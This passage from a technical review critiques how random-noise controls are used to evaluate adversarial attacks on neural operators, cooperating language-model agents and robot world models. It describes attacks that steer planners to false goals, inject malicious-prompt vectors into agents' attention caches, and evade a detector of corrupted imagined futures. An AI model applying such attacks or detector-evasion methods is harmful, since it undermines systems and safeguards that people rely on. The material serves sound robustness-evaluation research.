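In a large image, making a random noise direction orthogonal to the attack changes it little. With 150,528 values, the cosine between a random direction and the attack is typically about 0.003, so the two are already almost at right angles. In a latent of 192 values it is about 0.07, and removing the overlap can matter more. Even if a random orthogonal direction is harmless, a search at right angles to the attack could still find a harmful one, because *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds several adversarial dimensions around single images.

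Testing whether an attack steers a network toward a chosen target also requires a comparison with untargeted PGD at the same budget. Suppose a targeted attack sends a robot to a false goal in 60% of episodes, and random noise does so in 2%. The attack may have broken the robot's planning when the false goal happened to be nearby. If untargeted PGD also sends the robot there in 50% of episodes, most of the result is general damage. If it does so in 3%, the targeted attack is steering the robot.

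### Random changes to a reactor model's inputs

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four networks that stand in for a slow simulation of a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced reactors. Each network takes 102 inputs (the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall) and predicts pressure and velocity throughout the device. The attack replaced a few inputs with other values and succeeded if the prediction changed by more than 30% in relative L2 norm.

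The attackers used differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates and combines the better ones, so it needs no gradients. The control consisted of 50 random changes to each of 310 test cases, each altering the same number of inputs as the attack and drawing their new values from the same range.

| Network | Inputs changed | Random changes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 3 | 1.0% | 94.5% |
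| S-DeepONet | 10 | 8.7% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 10 | 1.6% | 62.3% |
| POD-DeepONet | 3 | 1.9% | 25.2% |
| POD-DeepONet | 10 | 8.7% | 29.6% |

Roy and colleagues matched the random changes to the search only in allowed range, although they describe them as equal in magnitude. Both methods could set an input to any value within one standard deviation of its average in the training data. The search could always choose the end of the range that moved the input further, while a random value usually fell in between. For an input that starts at its average, the random change is again 58% as large.

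The control also chose at random which inputs to change. Almost all of POD-DeepONet's sensitivity lies in a single input, which a random choice of k inputs includes with probability k/102. The control's success rate on this network rose roughly in proportion to k, from 0.6% with one input to 8.7% with ten, so the rate may mostly reflect how often the random choice included that input. Changing the same inputs as the attack, but giving them random values, would show whether the values matter too.

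The search also had more tries than the control, with up to 18,000 candidates for three inputs compared with 50 random draws. Every percentage for the control corresponds to a whole number of the 310 cases, which suggests that a case counted as a success if any of its draws worked. If each draw had a 1 in 5,000 chance of working on S-DeepONet, 50 draws would succeed on 1% of cases and 18,000 draws on 97%. Guessing would probably do worse than 97% in practice, because real cases vary in difficulty. The control shows that harmful changes are rare, but not that the search beats guessing with the same number of tries.

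Roy and colleagues also ran PGD, apparently on 50 cases. On POD-DeepONet, it succeeded on 0% of cases with three inputs and 6% with ten, no better than the random changes. Differential evolution reached 34% in the same comparison. A tester who ran only PGD might have concluded that direction does not matter for this network. When an attack does no better than its control, the first thing to check is the attack's gradient.

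### Noise in the input and noise in the latent

Noise added to the pixels and noise added to the latent test different things. Pixel noise has to pass through the encoder, so a pixel attack can outperform it just by moving the latent further. The tester can remove this difference in distance by adding a random vector directly to the latent, with the same length as the displacement the attack causes there. Any remaining difference between the attack and the control comes from how the later stages respond to direction.

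Running both controls shows whether the attack depends on how far it moves the latent or on the direction. If pixel noise does little harm but latent noise does as much as the attack, the attack works by moving the latent a long way, and almost any direction would work. If latent noise also does little, the later stages are sensitive to the particular direction.

The direction of a perturbation can matter a great deal when a planner ranks candidates by squared distance to a goal latent. Let z₁ and z₂ be the latents that two plans would lead to. Adding r to the goal latent changes the difference between their costs by −2(z₁ − z₂)·r. For a fixed length of r, the size of this change is largest when r lies along z₁ − z₂. For a random r of the same length in 192 dimensions, the change is typically about √192 ≈ 14 times smaller.

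Unlike pixel noise, latent noise can produce a latent that the encoder would never produce, and the network may then fail because the latent is abnormal. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that random changes to a latent in the language model Gemma 4 31B strongly disrupted answers that had been correct. Damage from a random control therefore doesn't prove that the direction of a perturbation is irrelevant. Vectors taken from other real inputs make a fairer comparison.

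The tester may also need to match the length of the resulting latent. In many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the latent, so adding one of length 10 to a latent of length 20 gives a latent of length about 22.4. Adding a vector of length 10 that points straight back towards zero gives a latent of length 10. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) separates the effects of length and direction by comparing a pure change of length with a rotation that moves the latent equally far. In this example, the latent would rotate by 29 degrees and keep its length of 20.

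### Random vectors between cooperating language models

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system of four language-model agents that pass each other their attention caches instead of written messages. They recorded how a malicious prompt changed these caches, extracted a common direction from the changes, and added it to the caches in clean runs. For the control, they drew three random arrays of the same shape, scaled each to the same L2 length, and added each in separate runs at the same agent, layer, position and strength.

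The system's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems averaged 0.620 when the extracted vectors altered both parts of the cache and 0.873 when random vectors did. In 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, attacked component and strength, the extracted vector did more harm than the average random vector.

Three draws are too few to show how often a random vector does severe damage. In one combination, average accuracy under the random vectors was 60.5% with a standard deviation of 46.4 percentage points, which is possible only if two of the draws left accuracy near 87% and the other cut it to about 7%. That last vector did far more harm than the extracted one, which left accuracy at 59%, but the average hides this.

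The random vectors' accuracy averaged 0.906 over all 36 combinations, higher than the 0.870 reported without any intervention, probably because the runs used different problems. The researchers used one set of 300 problems and one of 113. An accuracy of 0.870 is possible only with the larger set, and several of the control averages are possible only with the smaller one. For attacks on both parts of the cache, all nine extracted results and seven of the nine random averages are possible with 113 problems, so that comparison seems mostly sound. Some comparisons for attacks on an agent's internal state seem to mix the two sets.

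Wang and colleagues also chose the layers and strengths by how well the extracted vectors worked, then reused them for the control. Reusing them keeps the control at the same layers as the attack, but it favours the attack. Choosing the settings on one set of problems and comparing the vectors on another would remove this advantage. They tested the cache attacks on held-out problems, where the attacks kept 92.0% of their effect, but reported no random control there.

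Two stricter controls used real vectors. One set came from ordinary differences between clean runs, and the other from differences between clean runs that succeeded and clean runs that failed. Accuracy stayed between 0.885 and 0.938 when these vectors altered both parts of the cache, so moving the cache along directions in which it normally varies does not explain the damage.

### Repairing wrong answers

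Hu and colleagues used a random-direction control to test a repair for questions that the language model Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but wrongly after a rewrite. For 72 such failures, they recorded a latent near the end of the network for both wordings, then corrected the rewritten question's latent by moving it halfway to the original's. The controls for each case were eight random vectors and eight random vectors orthogonal to the correction, all matching its length to within 0.1%.

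| Vector added | Failures repaired | Average gain in the correct answer's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the true correction | 51.4% | 2.153 |
| Random | 2.78% | 0.013 |
| Random and orthogonal | 1.56% | −0.005 |

The control percentages are averages over draws. A rate of 2.78% corresponds to 16 successful repairs in 576 draws, eight for each of the 72 cases. Those 16 repairs could have come from as few as two cases or as many as 16, so the best of eight random vectors repaired between 2.8% and 22.2% of the failures. The true correction still does much better, but its lead over the best of eight may be smaller than its lead over the average draw.

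Vectors of equal length can also differ in how close they bring the latent to the original one. If the two latents start at distance D, adding half of the true correction reduces the distance to 0.5D, while adding an orthogonal vector of the same length increases it to 1.12D. The correction may therefore work because it brings the latent closer to the original, and any other vector that brought it equally close might work equally well.

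Hu and colleagues designed a mirror control to deal with this problem. They took a correction vector u from another question and split it into a part along the current question's own correction e, which has length 1, and a part at right angles to it. Reversing only the second part gives

u_mirror = 2(e·u)e − u,

which has the same length and ends at the same distance from the original latent. In Gemma, the real vector from another question had no advantage over its mirror image. The mirror image brought a later latent closer to its original value in 38 of 48 cases, and both kinds of vector repaired about 3% to 5% of failures.

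Another experiment on Qwen compared the true correction with random vectors and with vectors from other questions that had the same answer letter. The true correction repaired 16 of 37 failures, the other questions' vectors repaired 10 in 148 trials, and random vectors repaired none in 148. A control with only random vectors would not have shown the small effect that the corrections share.

Random controls can also have a large effect. In one test, replacing part of a failed question's latent with the corresponding part from a successful rewrite repaired 75.0% of 44 failures, while random replacements with the same lengths and angles repaired about 38.6%. Reporting only the first figure would have overstated the direction's contribution by about a factor of two.

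### Reading the gap

The ratio of the attack's effect to the control's effect depends on how the effect is measured. For a small angle φ in radians, one minus the cosine similarity is about φ²/2, so it grows with the square of the angle. A 60-fold ratio in this measure is therefore a ratio of √60, or about 7.7, in the angle. For example, values of 0.06 and 0.001 correspond to angles of about 20 and 2.6 degrees. Squared distances exaggerate the ratio in the same way.

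A ratio of 7.7 is unremarkable for a network that reduces many pixels to a short latent vector, since any linear encoder with LeWorldModel's dimensions has a ratio of at least 28 under an L2 budget.

A ratio between two results depends on whether it compares accuracies or error rates. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracies of 0.620 and 0.873 differ by a factor of 1.4, but the corresponding error rates, 0.380 and 0.127, differ by a factor of 3. The ratio of the two drops in accuracy has no useful meaning, because the random vectors did not lower accuracy below the reported clean figure. Reporting the difference of 25 percentage points avoids having to choose among these ratios.

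Ratios also become unstable when the control almost never succeeds. Roy and colleagues report that their search succeeded 98 times as often as random changes on S-DeepONet with three inputs. The random changes worked in only three of 310 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.8% for their success rate, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 34 to nearly 300. On NOMAD with three inputs, the random changes failed in all 310 cases and the reported ratio is infinite, although their true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

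Comparing the sizes of the noise and the attack at equal damage is often clearer than comparing their damage at equal size. The tester increases the noise until it does as much damage as the attack, then reports the ratio of the noise's size to the attack's. This ratio is the same whether damage is measured by an angle or its square, and it still works when the attack succeeds 100% of the time. If even the largest possible noise does less damage than the attack, the tester can report only a lower limit on the ratio.

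### What a passed control leaves open

An attack can outperform random noise by a wide margin and still be weak. In the earlier linear example, where the ratio was 310, an attack that achieved only a tenth of the possible gain would still outperform the noise 31-fold, so the control cannot replace the checks for a search that stopped too early.

Changes of equal length can also differ in visibility. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* describes a ship image that could pass for a car at first glance after a change of L2 length 1.12, and a horse image that remained clearly recognisable after a change of length 1.2.

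The control also doesn't show whether a perturbation works on other networks. When Roy and colleagues reapplied one-input attacks that had succeeded on S-DeepONet, 83.0% worked on that network but only 2.1% to 6.4% worked on the other three. In contrast, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found that perturbations made on adversarially robust vision models reliably transferred to other models. It shows the effect of equal-sized noise beside the transfer results, so readers can tell how much of the effect on another model comes from the perturbation's size alone.

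The direction that matters can also differ from one input to another. Hu and colleagues computed a separate correction for each question. In Gemma, corrections for different questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 within one type of rewrite and 0.34 between types. Random vectors of that dimension would have a similarity near zero, so the corrections are partly aligned but far from parallel. Whether a rewrite made Qwen fail also depended on the order of the answers. Of 32 rewrites that caused a failure under at least one of four orders, 28 did so under only one and none under all four.

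## Three published tests of world models, checked step by step

World models are a hard case for judging a PGD result, because a change to the pixels has to pass through an encoder, a prediction and often a planner before it affects a task. Three papers from 2026 report such attacks. Bhosikar and colleagues attacked LeWorldModel, Chen and colleagues attacked robot models that imagine the near future before acting, and Zhang and colleagues released ARB4WM, a benchmark of attacks on four agents of the Dreamer family. The attacks differ in their settings:

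| | Bhosikar and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | pull the latent to a false scene | push the imagined future away, or pull it to another | five losses on policy, value and latent |
| Start | random | clean frame | clean frame |
| Steps | 100 of ε/10, then 20 of one grey level | left as symbols | one of ε, or ten of ε/10 |
| Measure | independent probe, task success | cosine similarity, verifiers, task success | reward across budgets |
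| Random control | noise at up to twice the budget | noise at the same budget | noise at the same budget |

### A false scene for LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel's planner searches for actions that lead close to the goal picture's latent. In each of 30 rounds, it tries 300 action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. *LeWorldModel* tests the planner on four simulated tasks. In Push-T a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, in Two-Room an agent moves between rooms, in Reacher a two-jointed arm takes up a given pose, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube.

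Bhosikar and colleagues built a target by encoding a picture of the same scene with one object moved. PGD then lowered the squared distance between the attacked picture's latent and this target. They altered either the goal picture, once before the episode, or every camera frame the planner used. The gradient passes only through the encoder, which is differentiable. The encoder's last part contains batch normalisation, so its output depends on whether the network is in training or evaluation mode. They used evaluation mode throughout, as a deployed planner would.

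The attack took 100 sign steps from a random start, rounded the picture to whole grey levels, then took 20 more steps of one level each and kept the best result. On Push-T at 4/255, this moved the probe's estimate of the block's position nearer to a false position 17 pixels away in 73% of scenes. The rate was 71% with 20 + 20 steps and 57% with 5 + 5, so more steps of the same kind would probably have added little.

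The search was less thorough on Two-Room. It reduced the squared distance to the target by 91% at 4/255 but only 86% at 8/255, although every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The steps at 8/255 were twice as large and may have been too coarse. Starting the 8/255 search from the 4/255 result and keeping the best point would have guaranteed a reduction of at least 91%.

These are the planner's success rates after an attack on the goal picture, over 300 episodes for Push-T and 250 for each other task. In the "false goal" column, the planner received the actual picture of the false scene, which a perfect attack would imitate.

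| Task | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | False goal | Noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 87.7% |
| Two-Room | 86.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 87.2% |
| Reacher | 61.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 60.4% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 70.8% |

Attacking the camera frames did similar damage on Push-T, where success fell to 35.3% at 4/255 and stayed at 88.3% under noise.

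The noise control used whole numbers drawn uniformly from −8 to 8. Their mean square is 24, so their root mean square is 4.9 grey levels. An attack at 4/255 has a root mean square of at most 4. Over all 150,528 values on the 0-to-1 scale, the noise has an L2 length of about 7.5 and the attack at most 6.1. Where a value is already pure white, clipping removes half of the noise's squared length, but it also prevents the attack from brightening that value.

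The noise was therefore about 22% longer than the longest possible attack at 4/255, yet it had no measurable effect on the planner, so the attack's size cannot explain the fall from 87.0% to 32.3%. The noise is a weaker control for the attack at 8/255, which can be up to 63% longer than the noise.

The noise moved the latent by 0.06 to 0.42 units, while placing the block somewhere else required a move of 7 to 18 units. That is 17 to 43 times as far as the strongest noise moved it, which is unremarkable because the equivalent ratio for a linear encoder of this shape is at least 28 under an L2 budget. Better evidence of fragility is that 7 to 18 units is a large part of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, which is 19.7 units.

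An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, prove a bound that helps to explain why such small movements leave the plan alone. (JEPA is the family of models to which LeWorldModel belongs, which predict latents and not pixels.) Suppose an altered camera frame moves a plan's predicted end point from x to x̃, a distance of r, while the goal latent g stays fixed. The plan's cost, its squared distance to the goal, then changes by at most

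r(‖x − g‖ + ‖x̃ − g‖).

If a plan ends 5 units from the goal, its cost is the squared distance, 25. Moving the predicted endpoint by 0.42 changes the cost by at most 0.42 × (5 + 5.42), or 4.4, while moving it by 7 can change the cost by up to 7 × (5 + 12), or 119. The best plan stays the best if its cost is lower than every other plan's by more than the sum of the two plans' bounds. The r in this formula is the movement after the prediction, and An and colleagues warn that a predictor can enlarge or shrink the difference that leaves the encoder.

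*Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports that visual changes unrelated to the task substantially degraded planning in a model of this family. The noise result therefore covers independent pixel noise of this size, but may not extend to other visual changes that are irrelevant to the task.

Several results suggest that the planner pursued the false goal rather than merely breaking down. The share of Push-T episodes in which the block ended nearer the false position than the true one rose from 6% at a perturbation limit of 1/255 to 65% at 8/255. Re-rendering the true goal left success at 85.3%, so rendering alone was harmless on this task. For moderate shifts of the block, the probe's estimate of the disc's position changed by only a few pixels.

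The Two-Room result looks different. At 8/255, success was 30.0% with the attacked picture and 38.4% with the false goal itself. A picture that matched the false goal perfectly could not have done more damage than the false goal, so the remaining mismatch may have caused additional harm, although the gap could partly be chance.

Bhosikar's group also ran untargeted PGD, which moved the latent by 6.4 units at only 1/255 and disturbed the disc's encoded position. They report its effect on the latent but not on the planner. Giving the planner goal pictures made with untargeted PGD at 8/255 would show how much of the result comes from steering. If the block then ended nearer the false position in far fewer than 65% of episodes, steering would explain most of the result.

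**The Cube task.** On Cube, the attack brought the latent almost all the way to its target but lowered the planner's success rate by only 17 points. Even a perfect attack could have done little more, because the planner still succeeded in 55.6% of episodes when given the false goal directly. In the 183 episodes where the cube started within its goal area, success fell from 81.4% to 62.3%, presumably because the planner moved a cube that was already in place. In the other 67 episodes, which required moving the cube, success fell from 38.8% to 28.4%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4.5, so the data do not establish an effect in those episodes.

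On Reacher, the group's own renderer drew the chequered floor slightly shifted from its position in the training pictures. When it redrew a picture with the arm in the same pose, the encoder placed the new picture at a squared distance of 223 from the original. A real arm movement of 23 degrees produced a squared distance of only 193. Replacing the goal picture with a new rendering of the same pose, without any attack, cut success from 56.0% to 27.3%. If a tester had used that renderer for the false scenes, they would have blamed the attack for damage caused by the shifted floor.

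The renderer's fault could also hide damage done by the attack. When both the clean picture and the target came from the faulty renderer, PGD closed only 60% of the squared distance, compared with 82% on real pictures. The group fixed this by taking its Reacher targets from real frames of the same episode. It had found the fault by rendering the scene with nothing moved and measuring both the latent distance and the success rate. The same check works for any attack with a rendered target.

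LeWorldModel's built-in measure for detecting altered input is "surprise", the squared distance between the predicted and observed next latent. At a threshold that also flags 5% of clean clips, it flagged every clip with a single altered frame, but only 42% to 59% of clips in which all frames were altered to be consistent with the same false scene. Altering the goal picture does not affect surprise, because the model does not predict the goal.

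### Corrupting a robot's imagined future

Chen and colleagues tested three models on LIBERO, a simulated set of robot handling tasks. RynnVLA-002 predicts frames and actions through separate outputs of one network. LingBot-VA predicts the future as a continuous latent, which it can use to generate actions. LaDi-WM uses predicted latents to refine proposed actions.

Most of the measurements come from LingBot-VA, where no quantisation or overwritten cache blocks the gradient. The untargeted attack maximises one minus the cosine similarity between the imagined future under attack and the clean one. This loss has zero gradient at the clean frame, where the attack starts, so randomness in the model or an undocumented detail must have moved the attack off that frame.

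The published algorithm gives the number and size of the steps only as symbols, so readers can't judge whether the search finished. The scale of ε is also uncertain. Some values of ε reach 1.5, which exceeds the whole range of a 0-to-1 pixel scale, so the pixels probably run from −1 to 1. In that case, ε = 0.05 is about 6 grey levels and ε = 0.8 is 102.

**Corruption.** In the untargeted test on five tasks, the attack was about 60 times as strong as noise at the smallest budget and 4 times as strong at the largest. Converting the averages to angles gives a more modest picture:

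| ε | Attack, 1 − cosine | Noise, 1 − cosine | Attack, angle | Noise, angle | Ratio of angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 30° | 4° | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.006 | 37° | 6° | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.266 | 0.013 | 43° | 9° | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.109 | 58° | 27° | 2 |

If the noise was uniform between −ε and ε, it was also up to 42% shorter than the attack. Noise of full length would reduce the first ratio to about 5. The attack still has a clearly larger effect than noise, and the decoded pictures show smeared and doubled objects. The ratio falls at larger budgets because the effect of noise keeps growing while that of the attack starts to level off.

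The group argues that the damage is specific to the imagined future, because at ε = 0.1 the latents of future frames changed 24.5 times as much as the latent of the current frame. But the attack's objective included only the future frames, so one would expect those to change most. Measuring the same ratio for random noise would show whether the model amplifies any disturbance as it predicts further ahead.

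**Two verifiers.** A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an imagined future. The first rejected any future whose cosine similarity to the clean version fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it rejected all the attacked futures and none of the noisy ones. Since the attack lowers this same similarity, the result repeats what the table above shows, as the group partly acknowledges.

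The second, independent verifier compared an imagined future with typical clean futures for each task and selected the closest task. At ε = 0.2 it erred in one of eight attacked cases (12%) and in none of the noisy ones. The 95% intervals are 2% to 47% for the attacked cases and 0% to 32% for the noisy ones, so the test is too small to show whether the attack misleads an independent verifier.

Sample size also changed a third result. In a three-episode pilot, attacking a safety gate that aborts doubtful plans seemed catastrophic. With 179 episodes, the success rate after counting aborted runs fell by 0.18 to 0.39, and the group reports that figure.

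The group measured how much of the ordinary distance to the target the targeted attack closed. When the target was the future imagined for the same scene with a different instruction, the attack closed about half the distance, while noise moved the latent slightly away. When the target came from a different scene, the attack at ε = 0.2 closed an average of 0.207 of the distance over eight tasks, compared with −0.002 for noise. The independent verifier never accepted the false scene, and the decoded pictures still showed the original one.

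A share of 0.207 in ordinary distance equals 1 − 0.793², or 37%, in squared distance. The squared figure is the one to compare with the 82% to 97% that Bhosikar's group achieved on LeWorldModel at 8/255, though their false scenes differed from the true ones in a single object.

Chen and colleagues explain the result by saying that precise steering is impossible. They argue that a corrupted future can land anywhere outside the set of natural futures, while a steered one has to reach a particular point within it. This is plausible, but the comparison with noise shows only that the direction mattered, and a search that stopped too early would give the same numbers. For the same-scene target, the share closed stayed between 0.46 and 0.52 as the budget increased from 0.1 to 0.4, which could be a real limit or a stalled search.

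Testing PGD on a planted target would separate these explanations. The target would be the future that the model imagines from a frame altered within the budget. An allowed alteration is then known to produce that future, so if PGD cannot reach it either, the search is failing.

**The detector.** The group's detector measures how strongly the diffusion model would still change an imagined future, on the idea that a corrupted future looks unnatural to the model. Its AUC was 0.89 at ε = 0.1 and 1.00 at 0.2. The group then gave the attack a second aim, a low detector score, with weight λ:

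| λ | Corruption, 1 − cosine | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

The third row contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can escape detection only by giving up the corruption. An AUC of 0.31 means the detector usually scored the attacked future as more natural than the clean one, yet the corruption was still 0.156. That is more than the 0.135 they obtained at ε = 0.05, and about 12 times the noise figure at ε = 0.2. The attacker kept roughly three quarters of the effect, measured as an angle.

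The group built a planner on LaDi-WM that samples four candidate actions every five steps, predicts the outcome of each and picks the best. The abstract gives its success rates at ε = 0.01 as 0.70 and 0.05, which are the rates under random noise and under attack. Readers could easily mistake the 0.70 for the rate without any perturbation, which was 0.55 (11 of 20 episodes).

| ε | Noise | Attack |
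|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.03 | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.06 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The fall from the clean rate is therefore 50 points, not 65. This is still strong evidence for this one task. If the attack had no effect, the probability of a difference as large as 11 successes against 1 would be about 0.1% by Fisher's exact test. The higher success under weak noise is probably due to chance.

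The group's figures suggest that the attack's direction still matters at ε = 0.06, although the group says it does not, because noise also causes collapse at that budget. There were eight successes under noise and eleven without it, a difference that chance easily explains. There were none under attack, and chance would produce a gap that large between attack and noise only about 0.3% of the time.

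It is much less clear that the planner failed because it trusted the imagined future. At ε = 0.06, it succeeded in 12 of 20 episodes when Chen and colleagues gave the attacked picture only to the part that scores the candidates, and in none when they gave it only to the part that carries out the chosen action. The ranking of imagined futures was therefore not the cause. Chen and colleagues accept this, but add that the part that carries out the action also uses imagination to refine actions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that refinement from the effect of using the picture directly.

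A planner that chooses among its four candidates at random would make a useful comparison. If it also succeeded in about 11 of 20 episodes, the ranking contributed nothing even before the attack, so corrupting it could not have caused harm in this set-up.

The paper contrasts this failure with LingBot-VA acting in the ordinary way, without a planner, which it describes as robust. The policy's success rate was 97.8% without an attack, 96.6% with an attack on the imagined future at ε = 0.8, and 94.3% with a direct attack at ε = 1.5. When a single perturbation was used for all scenes, the success rate was 83% to 100% for ε from 0.8 to 1.2.

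Random noise in that last comparison cut the policy's success to zero. If the noise stayed within the same budgets, the attacks missed harmful perturbations that exist there. When random noise does more damage than an optimised attack, it is a standard sign that the search failed or the loss was unsuitable. The policy may well be robust at small budgets, but these results don't support robustness at large ones.

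### Five objectives in ARB4WM

A Dreamer agent learns a recurrent latent, a policy and a critic, and acts from that latent without planning at each step. Zhang and colleagues trained four versions that differ mainly in how they learn the latent: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. They tested each on ten handling tasks from MetaWorld and ten movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 20 runs per setting.

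Two of the five objectives are specific to world models. One pushes the latent away from its clean value. The other increases the difference between two distributions that a Dreamer agent forms for its latent, one predicted from the past and one that also uses the current frame. The table gives R2-Dreamer's scores and how often each objective was the strongest over all agents and tasks. A score of 1 means roughly full performance at every budget, and lower scores mean more damage.

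| Objective | Gradient at the clean frame | Control tasks | Handling tasks | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the predicted value | usually not zero | 0.350 | 0.497 | 32 of 80 |
| Make the policy more random | usually not zero | 0.381 | 0.468 | 28 of 80 |
| Change the policy (KL) | zero | 0.351 | 0.587 | 12 of 80 |
| Push the latent away | zero | 0.391 | 0.597 | 4 of 80 |
| Drive the two distributions apart | usually not zero | 0.421 | 0.651 | 4 of 80 |
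| Random noise | none used | 0.819 | 0.873 | not counted |

The gap between noise and every attack is large and appears for every reported combination of agent and benchmark. If the noise was uniform, matching its L2 length to the attack's would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

**The weaker latent objectives.** Pushing the latent away has no gradient at the clean frame except what the random part of the latent supplies, so the first step goes in an arbitrary direction. The one-step attack consists only of that step, and each score averages the one-step and ten-step versions. The last column therefore doesn't show that latents are poor targets.

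The ten-step version has little room to correct errors, because each step is ε/10 and a single step in the wrong direction leaves a pixel 0.2ε short of the budget. In the usual Dreamer design, the recurrent part of the latent for a given frame also depends only on earlier frames, so perturbing the frame under attack cannot change the half of the loss that measures movement in this part.

These handicaps don't fully explain the ranking. The KL objective nearly ties for first place on the control tasks despite having the same zero gradient, and the objective that drives the two distributions apart did the least damage even though its gradient is usable. A rerun from random starts, with 100 larger steps and separate scores for the one-step attack, would show how much of the ranking is due to the search.

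**Noise and the weakest agent.** The random baseline also changes how one reads the comparison between agents. The objective that drives the distributions apart gives a common reference for all four:

| Agent | Control: clean, noise, attack | Handling: clean, noise, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.94, 0.80, 0.40 | 1.00, 0.92, 0.55 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.93, 0.82, 0.42 | 0.98, 0.87, 0.65 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.90, 0.76, 0.38 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.66 |
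| Dreamer-Pro | 0.86, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.97, 0.63, 0.39 |

Noise alone does 47% as much damage to Dreamer-Pro as the attack does on the control tasks, and 59% as much on the handling tasks. For the other three agents, the figure is between 19% and 33%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Dreamer-Pro is weak because it sorts its latents into groups with sharp boundaries, so a small change can move a latent into another group. The figures would fit at least as well if Dreamer-Pro were sensitive to any disturbance of the image. The budgets are also large. The tests of attack timing used 0.04 to 0.12, or about 10 to 31 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1.

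**Attack timing.** The group altered only some of the frames on four control tasks. R2-Dreamer's scores were:

| Frames altered | Noise | Average of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.515 |
| First half | 0.935 | 0.712 |
| Second half | 0.936 | 0.782 |
| Every second | 0.922 | 0.740 |
| Every fourth | 0.954 | 0.934 |
| Every sixth | 0.962 | 0.953 |

Attacking the first half did more damage than attacking the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, in which early errors persist after the attack stops. The lower rows make that explanation doubtful. When three clean frames followed each attacked one, the attack did little more harm than noise. Clean frames therefore seem to repair the memory quickly, so errors from the first half should fade soon after the attack ends.

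The damage could instead persist through the physical situation. A simulated walker that fell during the attack is still on the ground afterwards and must get up before it can earn much reward, even if its memory has become accurate.

How strongly a perturbation persists in memory also depends on the network. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) altered one frame, measured the latent error one step later, and divided it by the error that the same change to the current frame caused in a model without memory. The ratio was 2.26 for one recurrent model and 0.65 for another with random latents, so neither strong persistence nor quick recovery is a general property of world models.

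A simple intervention can test whether the agent's memory or its body's position explains ARB4WM's timing result. Halfway through the episode, the tester rebuilds the agent's memory from the unaltered versions of the frames it has seen and the actions it took, leaving the simulated body where it is. The reward should recover if the memory caused the loss and stay low if the body's position did.

The group also tested whether the attacks transfer between agents, by giving each agent pictures optimised against another. The test used one Reacher task with budgets up to 0.16. The other three agents averaged about 0.23 to 0.24 on pictures made for Dreamer-InfoNCE, and about 0.44 to 0.45 on those made for Dreamer. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.16 is about 41 grey levels, which may be large enough for random noise to lower scores too. These scores must therefore be compared with the noise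 result for the same task and budgets before the damage can be attributed to a shared weakness.
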